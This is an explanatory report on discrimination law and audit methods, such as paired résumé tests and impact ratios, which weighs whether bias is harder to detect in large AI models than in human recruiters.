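# Why Bias in Large AI Models Can Be Harder to Detect than Bias in Human Decision-Makers

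## What counts as bias, and how it is shown when people decide

Employers, lenders and hospitals decide who gets a job, a loan or a treatment, and in most countries the law limits how far race, sex, age, religion and certain other traits may influence those decisions. Until recently, people made nearly all of them. A growing share now involves large AI models, which are general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of text or other data. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots. Both people and AI models can be biased, and scholars disagree about whose bias is harder to detect. This section starts with human decisions because discrimination law and the methods for measuring discrimination were developed around them.

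Two people applied for clerical jobs at different firms and were rejected. At one firm, a recruiter read the application for a minute and put it aside. At the other, a language model rated the application against the job advertisement, and nobody looked at it again. The first applicant can call the recruiter and ask why. She will probably hear that other candidates were a better fit, which may be true, a lie, or something the recruiter sincerely but wrongly believes. Still, if the case reaches court, her lawyers can question the recruiter under oath and read the e-mails.

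An applicant screened by a model may never learn that a model took part. If he finds out and complains, the employer may be unable to explain the decision. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Still, anyone with access to the model can resubmit the application under another name and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on a recruiter, who remembers the first reading and may be in a different state of mind by the second.

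### Bias, discrimination and the need for a standard

In this report, bias means a systematic shift in decisions that is caused by, or correlates with, a characteristic such as race or sex. A recruiter who marks an application down because the name on it sounds Black lets race cause the decision. Another recruiter never notices names but dislikes career gaps. If women take more career breaks than men, this recruiter will reject women more often, so the decisions correlate with sex even though no applicant was rejected because of her sex. The career gap is then a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment).

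Neither description establishes whether anyone did wrong. Discrimination is a narrower term for bias that the law forbids, and much bias in the wider sense is lawful. For example, a removal firm that hires only people who can lift a wardrobe will hire more men.

Calling a decision biased requires a reference standard to compare it with, either a trusted answer or at least an agreed measure. The standard is occasionally obvious, as when two applications differ only in the applicant's name and should get the same reply, but more often it is not. If a firm hires 60 per cent of its male applicants and 42 per cent of its female applicants, its decisions clearly differ by sex. Whether that difference is unwarranted depends on how well all the applicants would have done the job, and the firm never finds this out for the ones it rejected. Even for the people it hired, the measure of performance is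 debatable. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) ask what counts as good work by a shop cashier. It could be a balanced till, punctuality, returning customers or total sales, and a hiring rule that looks fair by one of these measures may look unfair by another.

An audit is a planned examination of a decision-maker for bias, carried out by its operator or an outsider. Audits of people go back decades. Much of the scholarship on audits of machines, including that of Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns purpose-built predictors, which are older and narrower than language models. A purpose-built predictor is a statistical model that learns from past cases to predict one stated outcome, such as loan default or a salesperson's revenue. Someone has to choose that outcome, the past cases and the facts about each applicant that the predictor may use,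 and an auditor can ask about each choice. Developers do not build a chatbot's language model to predict how a clerk will perform, so an argument that holds for a purpose-built predictor may fail for a large AI model. The literature does not always distinguish between the two.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that US law recognises, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It does not require hostility. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, an employer breaks the law by favouring men because he prefers their company, because his customers do, or even because he has accurate statistics showing that women leave the job sooner. Cases are harder when the employer's rule never mentions sex or race but the complainant says the employer adopted it to keep a group out. Under the US Constitution, the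 question is then whether the decision-maker adopted the rule because of its effect on the group or merely in spite of it. Most of the difficulty in proving disparate treatment comes from having to establish the decision-maker's reasons.

Disparate impact concerns neutral practices, and a claim has three steps. First, the complainant must show that the practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer must then show what US law calls business necessity, meaning that the practice is strongly connected to what the job requires. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a security firm that requires guards to run at a set speed, a test that fewer women pass. The head of the firm argues that a guard who can run a mile and a half in 12 minutes should catch the suspect in most chases. A judge with no experience of such chases must decide whether that is true.

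Even if the judge accepts the employer's defense, the employer can still lose at the last step in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the less discriminatory alternative (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(A)(ii)). According to HR-Guide's *EEO*, the complainant wins by showing that the employer refused another practice that would have served its legitimate interests without the disparate impact. For the security firm, that practice might be a sprint over the length of a typical chase, if women pass it as often as men.

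Lawyers have defended the disparate impact rule on two grounds, and the choice between them affects how well the rule transfers to machines. The first is that the rule is meant to expose hidden motives, because an employer with no good reason for a practice that excludes women probably had a bad one. The second is that the rule is meant to stop practices that keep already subordinated groups down, whatever the motive. The first ground is an awkward fit for machines, since it is odd to ascribe motives to them at all.

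The nearest terms in EU law are direct and indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" let complainants compare their treatment with that of a hypothetical person when no real comparison is available. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Courts consider whether there is a less discriminatory alternative as part of deciding whether the means are necessary, not as a separate step.

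How big a disparity has to be before anyone must justify it is a matter on which US agencies have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. One divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, and the result is the impact ratio. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the firm selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, so this firm can expect questions. With 48 women, it would have reached 0.80 and generally have avoided them. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows smaller differences to count where they are significant, and in small pools one person can change the ratio considerably. For example, 6 of 10 men against 4 of 10 women gives 0.67, and one more woman raises it to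 0.83. The rule's future is also uncertain. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule are unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The ratio is a useful calculation whether or not the rule survives.

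### Remarks, comparisons and statistics

The most direct evidence of bias in a person is their own statement of it. In a 2019 case against Sactacular Holdings, an adult retail chain, the EEOC alleged that employees at two separate shops had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites the case as an example of disparate treatment across a whole company. Most cases are harder to prove, because memos that state a discriminatory motive are rare, and people lie about their reasons or, often, do not know them. A manager may testify truthfully that she picked the candidates who seemed like good workers, and the court still would not know whether bias affected her choices.

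If no remark or document shows bias, the complainant can compare herself with the people who did better, such as the successful candidate or the colleagues who got the promotion she missed. If one of them had less experience and a weaker degree, the employer needs to explain the choice. But there are seldom enough people to compare. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired 10 people into a job over five years, where 20 qualifications might matter. Hardly any two candidates will match on all 20, so the employer can nearly always name something that the winner had and the complainant lacked. A shorter list would help, but making one requires knowing which qualifications predict good work, and therefore what good work is.

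Statistics on a whole workforce get round the shortage by pooling many decisions. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that a large enough disparity can by itself establish a prima facie case of intentional discrimination, which the employer must then answer. The EEOC's compliance manual, quoted by Kline and colleagues, gives the example of a company where Black people make up 20 per cent of applicants for manufacturing jobs and 22 per cent of the available workers, but none of the 87 jobs filled over six years goes to a Black applicant. If each job had a one-in-five chance of going to a Black applicant, the probability of that result would be about four in a billion.

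Real workforces rarely look like that, and a smaller gap has more possible explanations. Perhaps few members of the group applied, or few had the training. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that Black Americans are 15 per cent of the college-age population but 6 per cent of students at top private universities. Something is clearly holding Black students back, but the figures do not show whether it lies in the admissions office or the schools, and a court needs a particular decision and a defendant. Statistics also do not decide an individual case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Supreme Court refused to overturn a Black defendant's death sentence despite evidence that Georgia's courts imposed the penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim White. The Court required proof of discrimination in his own case.

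In the United States, much of the data used to show bias in employment comes from reports on workforce make-up that private employers with at least 100 staff have sent to the EEOC each year since 1966. The agency has used these reports to set enforcement priorities and to inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). In July 2026 its commissioners voted two to one to propose ending the requirement. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate by pushing them to diversify. The EEOC (2026) took comments on the proposal until 24 August. If it becomes final, the agency will lose a routine source of data on who works where, whether a person or a model did the screening.

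### Paired tests

With all the methods so far, researchers try to reconstruct decisions after they are made. In a paired test, the tester prompts new decisions by submitting applications that are alike except for a cue, a detail that indicates the applicant's group to the decision-maker. The tester then compares the replies.

Early studies of hiring bias sent actors to job interviews. Researchers matched a White and a Black actor on height, weight, age, dialect and dress, and coached them for days. Critics still objected that any two people differ in many other ways an interviewer might notice. The actors also knew what the study was about, so they could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the expected result. Using paper applications instead of actors removes both problems.

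The best-known test of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They usually sent four invented résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry names common among Black Americans and rare among White Americans, and the other two carried names common among White Americans and rare among Black Americans. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested.

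Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with Black-sounding names. An applicant with a White-sounding name therefore needed about 10 applications to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black-sounding name needed about 15. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants can explain the overall gap.

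The names might have signaled social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked at the education of mothers who chose each name and found little relation to callbacks. They also list weaknesses that no analysis could fix: a callback is not a job offer, some employers may not have noticed the names, many Black Americans do not have distinctive names, and people find work through friends as well as newspapers.

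Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and with a different aim, which was to find out which companies discriminate. They picked 108 of the largest US employers and tried to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county, with four pairs of applications per job. That came to 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 per cent of those with distinctively Black names, and Kline and colleagues put the gap at 2.1 points after adjusting for the other traits they varied. (Later papers sometimes give other figures. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who ran a similar test on language models, credit the study with a gap of 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation.)

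The gaps in the two experiments are fairly similar in percentage points, but their impact ratios are further apart. The 2004 callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, well under four-fifths, while the 2022 contact rates give 0.92, well over it. The 2022 ratio is closer to one because the large firms contacted far more applicants of both races. Even so, the 2022 gap is practically impossible to explain by chance in so large a sample. A group of employers can therefore treat applicants differently by race on average, beyond reasonable doubt, and still pass the usual check for disparate impact.

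The averages also hid differences between firms. Male and female applicants did equally well overall only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women by similar amounts. On race, Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 per cent, or about one of the 23. Those firms accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that applicants with Black-sounding names lost. Firms that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller gaps. The researchers also checked whether the gaps varied with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website. They found limited variation, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between firms. The experiment is therefore probably close to a pure test of people.

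### What a paired test cannot reach

The applications in these tests differed in more than the name, because a recruiter who received two identical résumés under different names would realize it was a test. Kline and colleagues therefore drew schools, past jobs and layouts at random for every applicant, left a day or two between pairs, and relied on large numbers to even out the differences. This means a single pair proves almost nothing, since a recruiter who called only the White-sounding applicant may have preferred her last employer.

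Bertrand and Mullainathan's results show the problem in individual advertisements. Employers treated the races equally in 88 per cent of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody back. Applicants with White-sounding names did better in 111 advertisements, and those with Black-sounding names did better in 46. If race had played no part, the two counts should have been about the same, so some of the 111 employers must have discriminated. But nobody can tell which ones did, because each could answer, perhaps honestly, that it chose on the merits.

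A single decision cannot show whether a recruiter has a consistent tendency or was influenced by something temporary, such as their mood that day. Separating the two would require giving the same recruiter the same application many times, changing only the name. This is not possible because the recruiter would remember the application, and because their mood, their workload and the applications they had just read would also vary between readings.

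Testers can learn more about discrimination at individual jobs by sending more applications to each one. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) worked out how much an experimenter can learn about the spread of callback rates between jobs from a given number of résumés per job. They concluded that fairly small changes to existing designs would allow reliable monitoring of illegal discrimination. But testers can send only a limited number of fictitious applications to one vacancy. The 2022 experiment could name firms because it sent up to 1,000 applications to each. For individual jobs, it could show only that at least 7 per cent of all the jobs, and at least 20 per cent of those at the 23 firms, discriminated against Black names. It could not identify which jobs these were, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to find out whether her own recruiter discriminated.

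Tests also stop at the first reply, so they miss bias that appears only at the interview or in the pay offer. They don't detect bias against applicants who are better or worse qualified than the invented ones, either.

### Four observers

How much of this evidence someone can collect depends on which of four positions they are in, whether the decision-maker is a person or a model.

The person affected has only one decision and whatever explanation came with it. She usually does not know the details of other people's applications, so she cannot make the comparisons that most proof of bias depends on. Even so, more than 88,000 workers a year complain to the EEOC.

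An outside tester, such as a researcher, journalist or campaign group, can generate many decisions but sees only the replies. Testers also depend on access, and Kline and colleagues had to drop some firms partway through when new technical barriers appeared on the firms' job sites. US law has not settled whether organisations that test employers have standing to sue. It is also unclear whether test results alone would win a disparate treatment case, though they may help to build one or help investigators decide where to look.

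The operator is the organisation that uses the recruiter or the model to make decisions, which in hiring is the employer. It holds the applications, outcomes and personnel files, and it can compare recruiters with one another and ask them to explain their reasoning. It has access to far more information than the tester, but it also has a reason not to investigate too closely, because whatever it finds may be used in court.

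A court or a regulator can demand evidence from the operator, including e-mails, hiring records and testimony. But they can get only what somebody recorded or remembers, and a recruiter's minute with an application may leave no record or memory. Regulators also use this power sparingly when nobody has complained. According to Kline and colleagues, in fiscal years 2016 to 2019 EEOC commissioners filed an average of 13 charges a year on their own initiative, and the agency opened about 138 investigations a year under the age-discrimination and equal-pay laws without a complaint.

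## The case that bias is harder to detect in AI

Discrimination law relies on people noticing that something is wrong, because regulators seldom open a case unless somebody complains. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that automated decisions remove most of the reasons a person would have to complain. They wrote before chatbots became common, and their argument covers any software that sorts people, from purpose-built predictors to systems that choose which advertisements someone sees. They base it on European law and cases, not an experiment comparing people with machines.

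### What the rejected applicant no longer sees

People discriminate out of prejudice, or out of habits and stereotypes they are unaware of, and either can show in their behaviour. An interviewer might joke about maternity leave, or turn cold when a candidate walks in wearing a headscarf. Wachter and colleagues treat such behaviour as a signal that prompts the victim to ask questions. Software has no attitudes to reveal, so it can treat people unequally without giving this signal. The applicant in the Sactacular case learned of the alleged policy against men because employees told him. If the company's website had filtered out men, he would probably have received a polite standard e-mail and applied elsewhere.

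Messingschlager and Appel (2026) note in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* that people tend to see AI as rather objective. Someone who holds that view has less reason to suspect bias when a model rejects an applicant than when a manager does.

Victims of biased AI also can't see how others were treated. Employees see which colleagues get promoted, and shoppers can compare the prices on a supermarket shelf, but an online customer sees only the price on her own screen. A woman who isn't shown a job advertisement because of her profile has even less evidence of bias, since she never applied and nobody rejected her. If she does suspect bias, it is unclear whom she should compare herself with. For a job at a company such as Amazon, the comparison group could be everyone the advertisement might have reached, everyone who applied, or only the applicants with the minimum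 qualifications.

Wachter and colleagues compare two ways that women could miss out on a pilot's job. In the first, an airline announces that it hires only pilots taller than 1.80 metres. (The example is based on a case about Lufthansa's 1.65-metre minimum, which Germany's Federal Labour Court heard in 2016.) The rule does not mention sex, but anyone can look up the heights of men and women and work out that it excludes far more women, without seeing the airline's files. In the second, a website sorts its visitors into profiles and shows the pilot vacancy to only some of them. A woman who misses it does not know which facts about her went into the profile, whether those facts correlate with sex, who else shares her profile, or how the site treated everyone else, so she cannot work out whether it excluded more women than men.

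Much of the contrast, though, comes from whether the rule is published. An applicant learns little more from an airline recruiter who privately dislikes short candidates than from the website. A company could also publish the criteria its software applies.

### Unfamiliar groups and unexpected proxies

Judges have often recognised indirect discrimination by common sense. They could see without statistics that penalising part-time workers would mostly hurt women, because they knew who worked part-time. Wachter and colleagues doubt that this intuition will work on software, which organisations value because it finds connections that people would miss. An instruction not to promote women is obviously suspect. An instruction to promote only people who play football is less blatant, but most people would still see the problem. Few people, however, could say how Facebook likes, clicks or browsing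 habits correlate with sex or ethnicity, so a decision based on them would not seem suspect.

Software may sort people into groups that do not correspond to any protected characteristic, such as browser type or house number (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). This practice could escape non-discrimination law and still be unfair, for instance by reinforcing social inequality.

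These are two separate problems, and only one concerns detection. If a lender charges more to people who use a certain browser, and browser use is unrelated to race, sex or any other protected characteristic, better detection would not help the borrowers, who would need a change in the law. If browser use does correlate with race, the browser is a proxy, and an investigator can find the effect without guessing the proxy by comparing what borrowers of different races paid. An unexpected proxy is therefore mainly a problem for a judge who reads the criteria and relies on intuition. It is much less of a problem for someone who can compare outcomes by group, provided that somebody has recorded the groups.

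### Systems that do not divide into rules

Complex institutions can also be hard to judge, but courts can examine their parts separately. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2015 case about government housing before Hungary's Equal Treatment Authority. The housing system was complicated, but it consisted of separate policies, and the adjudicators could assess whether each one satisfied the law. For example, if a rule requires tenants to have lived in the town for a certain number of years, adjudicators can ask whom it excludes and why the housing authority needs it, without considering the rest of the system. Isolating a rule also makes the statistics more persuasive, because its effect is no longer mixed with other effects and the choice of statistical test matters less.

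A complex machine-learning model cannot be separated into parts in this way. A language model contains billions of numerical values, and many of them contribute to every answer, so no single part contains the policy on career gaps. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Towfigh, makes the related argument that anti-discrimination law presupposes a specific decision by a specific entity using identifiable criteria, and that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) offers no equivalent target.

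Whether the change makes bias harder to detect depends on what the model replaces. Replacing a written housing policy with a language model clearly makes bias harder to detect, because a judge can no longer read the rules the authority applies. The loss is much smaller when the model replaces a recruiter. Nobody can divide a recruiter's judgement into separate policies either, and a recruiter who lists her criteria may be wrong about them. The Hungarian example is therefore a stronger argument against replacing a rulebook with a model than against replacing a person with one.

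### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), on which Wachter and colleagues draw, gives three reasons why outsiders cannot follow how a machine-learning system reaches its results. First, companies and governments keep the details secret. Second, most people cannot read code. Third, the system combines a very large number of features in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning, so even an expert with the full code and data may fail to follow it.

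The distinction is useful because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A court can order a company to end its secrecy, and a complainant who cannot read code can hire someone who can, but neither measure makes a complex model understandable.

Organisations running automated systems may restrict evidence to protect their intellectual property as well as to avoid litigation, according to Wachter and colleagues. Employers also keep secrets about human decisions, but they can hardly claim a recruiter's opinions as a trade secret. Employers often rent large AI models from developers. They then have the applications and the results, but usually not the training data, so they may be unable to explain a rejection even if they want to.

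Opacity caused by technical illiteracy has the weakest parallel in human decision-making. A lawyer can cross-examine a recruiter without an engineering degree, and jurors have spent their lives judging whether people are telling the truth, though they may judge badly. Complexity may make human decisions just as hard to examine, since nobody can trace a recruiter's decision through her brain. She can still answer questions in terms that other people understand, but how informative her answers are is disputed.

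### Bias that nobody intended

Courts looking for disparate treatment want to know the decision-maker's reasons. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes how a predictor can discriminate even when nobody involved had a bad reason. The *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) made the same argument to the EEOC, with hiring as the main example.

Bias can start with the choice of a measure for good work, since each possible measure may affect protected groups differently. It can also come from the past cases from which the computer learns. If an employer used to turn away graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the computer will learn to do so as well. If managers underrated disabled workers who performed as well as others, the computer cannot detect that the ratings were wrong. The records may also contain too few people from some groups. For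 example, if a few older employees excel at a job but have different backgrounds from their many younger colleagues, the computer will learn mostly from the younger ones and undervalue applicants who resemble the older ones.

Crude information causes a subtler problem. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may be weak evidence of whether she can do the job. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so the employer overlooks more of their able candidates. More detailed information would correct the error, but the employer may decide that it isn't worth the money.

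Finally, a predictor can disadvantage a group even when the data are accurate. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv, a company that estimated which employees would soon quit, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance from a given workplace can correlate strongly with race. Evolv therefore left the factor out, but other companies kept it.

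Barocas and Selbst conclude that because such discrimination emerges from the data rather than from anyone's choice, people may find it exceptionally difficult to trace its source or explain it to a court. Their claim is about finding the source of a bias, which isn't necessary for detecting it. An employer that sees its predictor rejecting Black applicants at twice the rate of White ones has found a disparity, whatever caused it. The Evolv example even suggests that a company willing to look can sometimes find the source as well. But the cause still matters in court, where the complainant may have to identify the practice that did the harm, and to anyone trying to repair the system.

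Barocas and Selbst were writing about purpose-built predictors, and an investigator can ask to see the past cases that such a predictor learned from. A language model that screens applicants learned mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, much of it from the internet. The bias of earlier decision-makers can still enter through that text, but it is harder to trace because there is no list of past hires to examine. In this respect large models are more like people than purpose-built predictors are, because a recruiter's prejudices come from a lifetime of examples that nobody recorded.

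### Bias in generated text and images

A predictive model produces scores, which are easy to compare with each other, whereas generative AI produces text and images. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Mittelstadt, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Wachter, 2024) argues that bias in this content takes two forms, one much more visible than the other.

Demeaning content can appear in a single output, where any reader can recognise it. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive remarks in less than a day, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it. When a German civil rights group asked Aleph Alpha's language model Luminous to complete a sentence beginning "Muslims are", one completion was "the enemies of humanity". This kind of bias is no harder to notice than an insult from a person, and the output leaves a written record.

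What Hacker and colleagues call inadequate representation is visible only across many outputs. They cite the Washington Post's 2023 tests of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. When asked for a person receiving social services, it produced only non-White people, most of them dark-skinned, although 63 per cent of Americans who received food stamps were White. Requests for a "productive person" produced only men, most of them White and in suits, and every picture of someone cleaning showed a woman. No single picture is objectionable. Some cleaners are women, so a user who asks for one picture of a cleaner and gets a woman cannot tell from it whether the generator is biased.

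Randomness also makes bias harder to detect. Most generative models include a random element, so the same request rarely gives the same output twice, and an observer has to count results over many requests. Suppose a generator shows a man in 70 per cent of its pictures of doctors, and a tester has chosen an even split as the reference standard. If 7 of the first 10 pictures show men, the evidence is weak, because a generator with no preference would produce 7 or more men about 17 per cent of the time. If 70 of the first 100 do, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because a generator with no preference would produce 70 or more men in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 pictures.

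Text can hide the same pattern more thoroughly than pictures. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan, Pu and others of gender bias in reference letters written by language models. Its title begins *"Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model"*. Both descriptions are compliments, so Kelly's prospective employer, who reads only her letter, cannot tell that a man with the same record would have received a different kind of praise.

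These difficulties are serious for Kelly but minor for a tester, who can ask the model for a hundred letters for Kelly and a hundred for Joseph in an afternoon. No human referee would write that many. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI makes choices about representation more visible, because a wider range of users can test the outputs and contest them. That is plausible for a public chatbot or image generator, but less so for a model inside an employer's hiring system, where applicants see neither the instructions nor the output.

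### How much signal is really lost

Many human decisions gave few signals of bias to begin with, which weakens the argument from lost signals. In the résumé experiments of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of Kline and colleagues, employers discriminated by not calling applicants back, without insulting anyone. An applicant who hears nothing learns equally little whether a recruiter or a model made the decision, so automation removes hardly any signal at the stage of sorting applications.

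Using AI removes more of the signs of bias when it replaces face-to-face contact. An interview lets the candidate observe the interviewer, and promotion decisions take place among colleagues who talk. If a model conducts the interview or ranks the staff, people have fewer chances to notice bias. These signs were unreliable even in person, because an interviewer may be rude to everyone, or may be charming and still never hire a Black candidate.

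Comparisons with other applicants were also hard to get before automation. Wachter and colleagues themselves note that in *Kelly* (2011) and *Meister* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that people who suspected discrimination had no right to personal data about the other candidates. They add that people across the EU rarely use the existing complaint procedures. Barocas and Selbst thought it a lesser worry that prejudiced employers would use data to disguise their motives, reasoning that most employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that these employers would gain little. Contrary to Wachter and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect.

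The argument that bias is harder to detect in AI is strongest for the person affected by the decision. She loses some of the clues that might reveal bias, though fewer than a comparison with openly prejudiced managers would suggest. She may not know that a model made the decision, and there is no colleague or careless interviewer to reveal the reason. An outside tester who can send the model invented applications does not need such clues, and neither does an operator that can sort its own records by race and sex. Wachter and colleagues accept this when they call for periodic testing and propose a standard statistic that systems would produce for judges and regulators.

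They think it very likely that without regulation, only the organisations running the systems will have the data and expertise to do such testing. If an organisation withholds information, courts in the EU can make it prove that it did not discriminate. But they can do this only after someone brings a claim, and an applicant whom a model filtered out may never suspect that she has one.

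## The case that bias is easier to detect in AI

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination will be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, or at least that lawmakers could make it easier. They have in mind an investigator who already knows that women are doing worse than men and wants to find out why, rather than an applicant who suspects nothing. The investigator can examine the data that went into an algorithm and run the algorithm again with one thing changed, neither of which she can do with a person. Their argument concerns purpose-built predictors, which organisations use for repeated decisions such as hiring, lending and bail.

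### Asking people for their reasons

People accused of discrimination may lie, but Kleinberg and colleagues write more about those who are honest and may not know why they chose as they did. They cite experiments that Latané and Darley published in 1969, in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. However the experimenters put the question, participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and others, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. Sixty per cent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

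Neither experiment was about hiring, and a manager who takes careful notes may know her own reasons better than the participants did. But many managers would have little to write down. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research which found that hiring managers look at a résumé for six seconds on average and spend 80 per cent of that time on six items, including the applicant's name. How managers weigh these items is largely unknown.

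To show what this means in court, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a property firm that has hired fewer women than men. The woman suing it has more schooling than the men it hired, as do most of its female applicants. The firm replies that it gives more weight to work experience, and the men have more of it. Her lawyers say the firm came up with this reason after it had made its hiring decisions. The court cannot tell who is right, because the firm never wrote down a hiring formula, its managers reveal nothing in their testimony, and colleagues' reports of sexist conversations are inconclusive.

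Suppose the firm had used an algorithm instead. The lawyers obtain it and the data behind it, and their experts run it on men and women who are otherwise similar. It treats them alike, but the experts see that the firm built it to predict sales in an employee's first year, which reduces the number of women hired. When they rebuild it to predict sales over two years, the disparity goes away and the firm's total sales barely change. The firm would then struggle to defend its choice, because the experts have found a less discriminatory alternative and measured its effect on sales.

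The example is a favorable case for the algorithm, because the firm kept all its records and handed them over, and the first alternative the experts tried happened to work. But even with full cooperation, nobody could have run the same test on the managers by replacing their idea of a good salesperson with a different one.

### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the word "algorithm" covers two programs. One, the screener, takes facts about an applicant and returns a score. The other, the trainer, produces the screener from records of past cases.

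For hiring, those records are like a spreadsheet with a row for each past employee. Some columns hold facts from the employee's application, and at least one holds a measure of job performance. People choose which employees to include, which facts to collect and which measure of performance to use. The trainer then finds the combination of facts that best predicts that measure, and the developers test the resulting screener on records they held back from training.

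The screener's weights come from the data. If left-handed police officers have done as well as right-handed ones, the trainer will give handedness no weight. But the police department chooses how to measure performance. If it counts arrests, the screener will favour applicants likely to make many arrests, and those who would get on well with local residents may rank lower.

Because of this division of labour, Kleinberg and colleagues think nobody needs to read the code. They accept that it is mathematically impossible to tell what an algorithm will do from its code alone, because one has to run it to find out. This is true of programs in general, though an engineer can work through a short scoring formula by hand. The investigator can instead check what the developers gave the trainer and experiment with the screener it produced.

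An outside expert can check for bias by repeating the training. If an engineer has hidden a penalty for female applicants in the firm's code, a new screener trained on the same data, with the same outcome and inputs, should predict noticeably better than the firm's, and the difference exposes the penalty. The expert can also run the firm's training algorithm on invented records in which Black employees outperform White ones. If the resulting screener still ranks White applicants higher, somebody has probably tampered with the algorithm.

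Repeating the training won't reveal bias in the measure of performance, however. If that measure is biased because managers underrate women, for example, the expert's new screener will reproduce the bias and its results will match the original's. The investigator therefore has to question the choice of outcome separately, and the employer's own records can help. A firm that trained its screener to predict punctuality may tell the court that it values punctuality above everything else, but years of appraisals and promotions may show that it never did.

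The investigator can experiment more directly on the screener. She can add a high-school diploma to the record of an applicant who lacks one, leave everything else the same, and see whether his score rises enough to get him the job. She can repeat this for every applicant on file. Because she needs only permission to run the screener, this part of the argument applies most easily to large AI models, though whether such tests work well on them is disputed.

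### Dividing a gap into four parts

A gap between groups does not show where the trouble lies. Kleinberg and colleagues trace it to four possible sources.

The first is the outcome that the trainer has to predict. A data-entry firm might measure its staff by hours at the office instead of by how much data they enter, which may make women with children at home look less productive than they are.

The choice of inputs can also introduce bias. An employer that records where applicants went to high school but not their grades will miss able applicants from poor schools, much as one that relies on a university's reputation overlooks able graduates of lesser-known universities.

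The training procedure, including the choice of past cases, can also create a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. Records of the women he hired would understate what female applicants can do. A firm could even deliberately hire the weakest minority applicants for a while to create a bad record.

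Finally, the groups may differ before anyone applies, for example because one had worse schools. That difference may result from discrimination by someone else, but the employer's algorithm did not create it.

In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues put this into a formula. Let D stand for the difference between the two groups' averages on some score. Then f is an applicant's true productivity, g is the outcome the designer chose to measure, h is the ideal prediction of that outcome from the inputs collected, and t is the score that the trained screener actually gives:

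D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is always true. It is useful because each term on the right corresponds to one source: outside differences, outcome, inputs and training, in that order.

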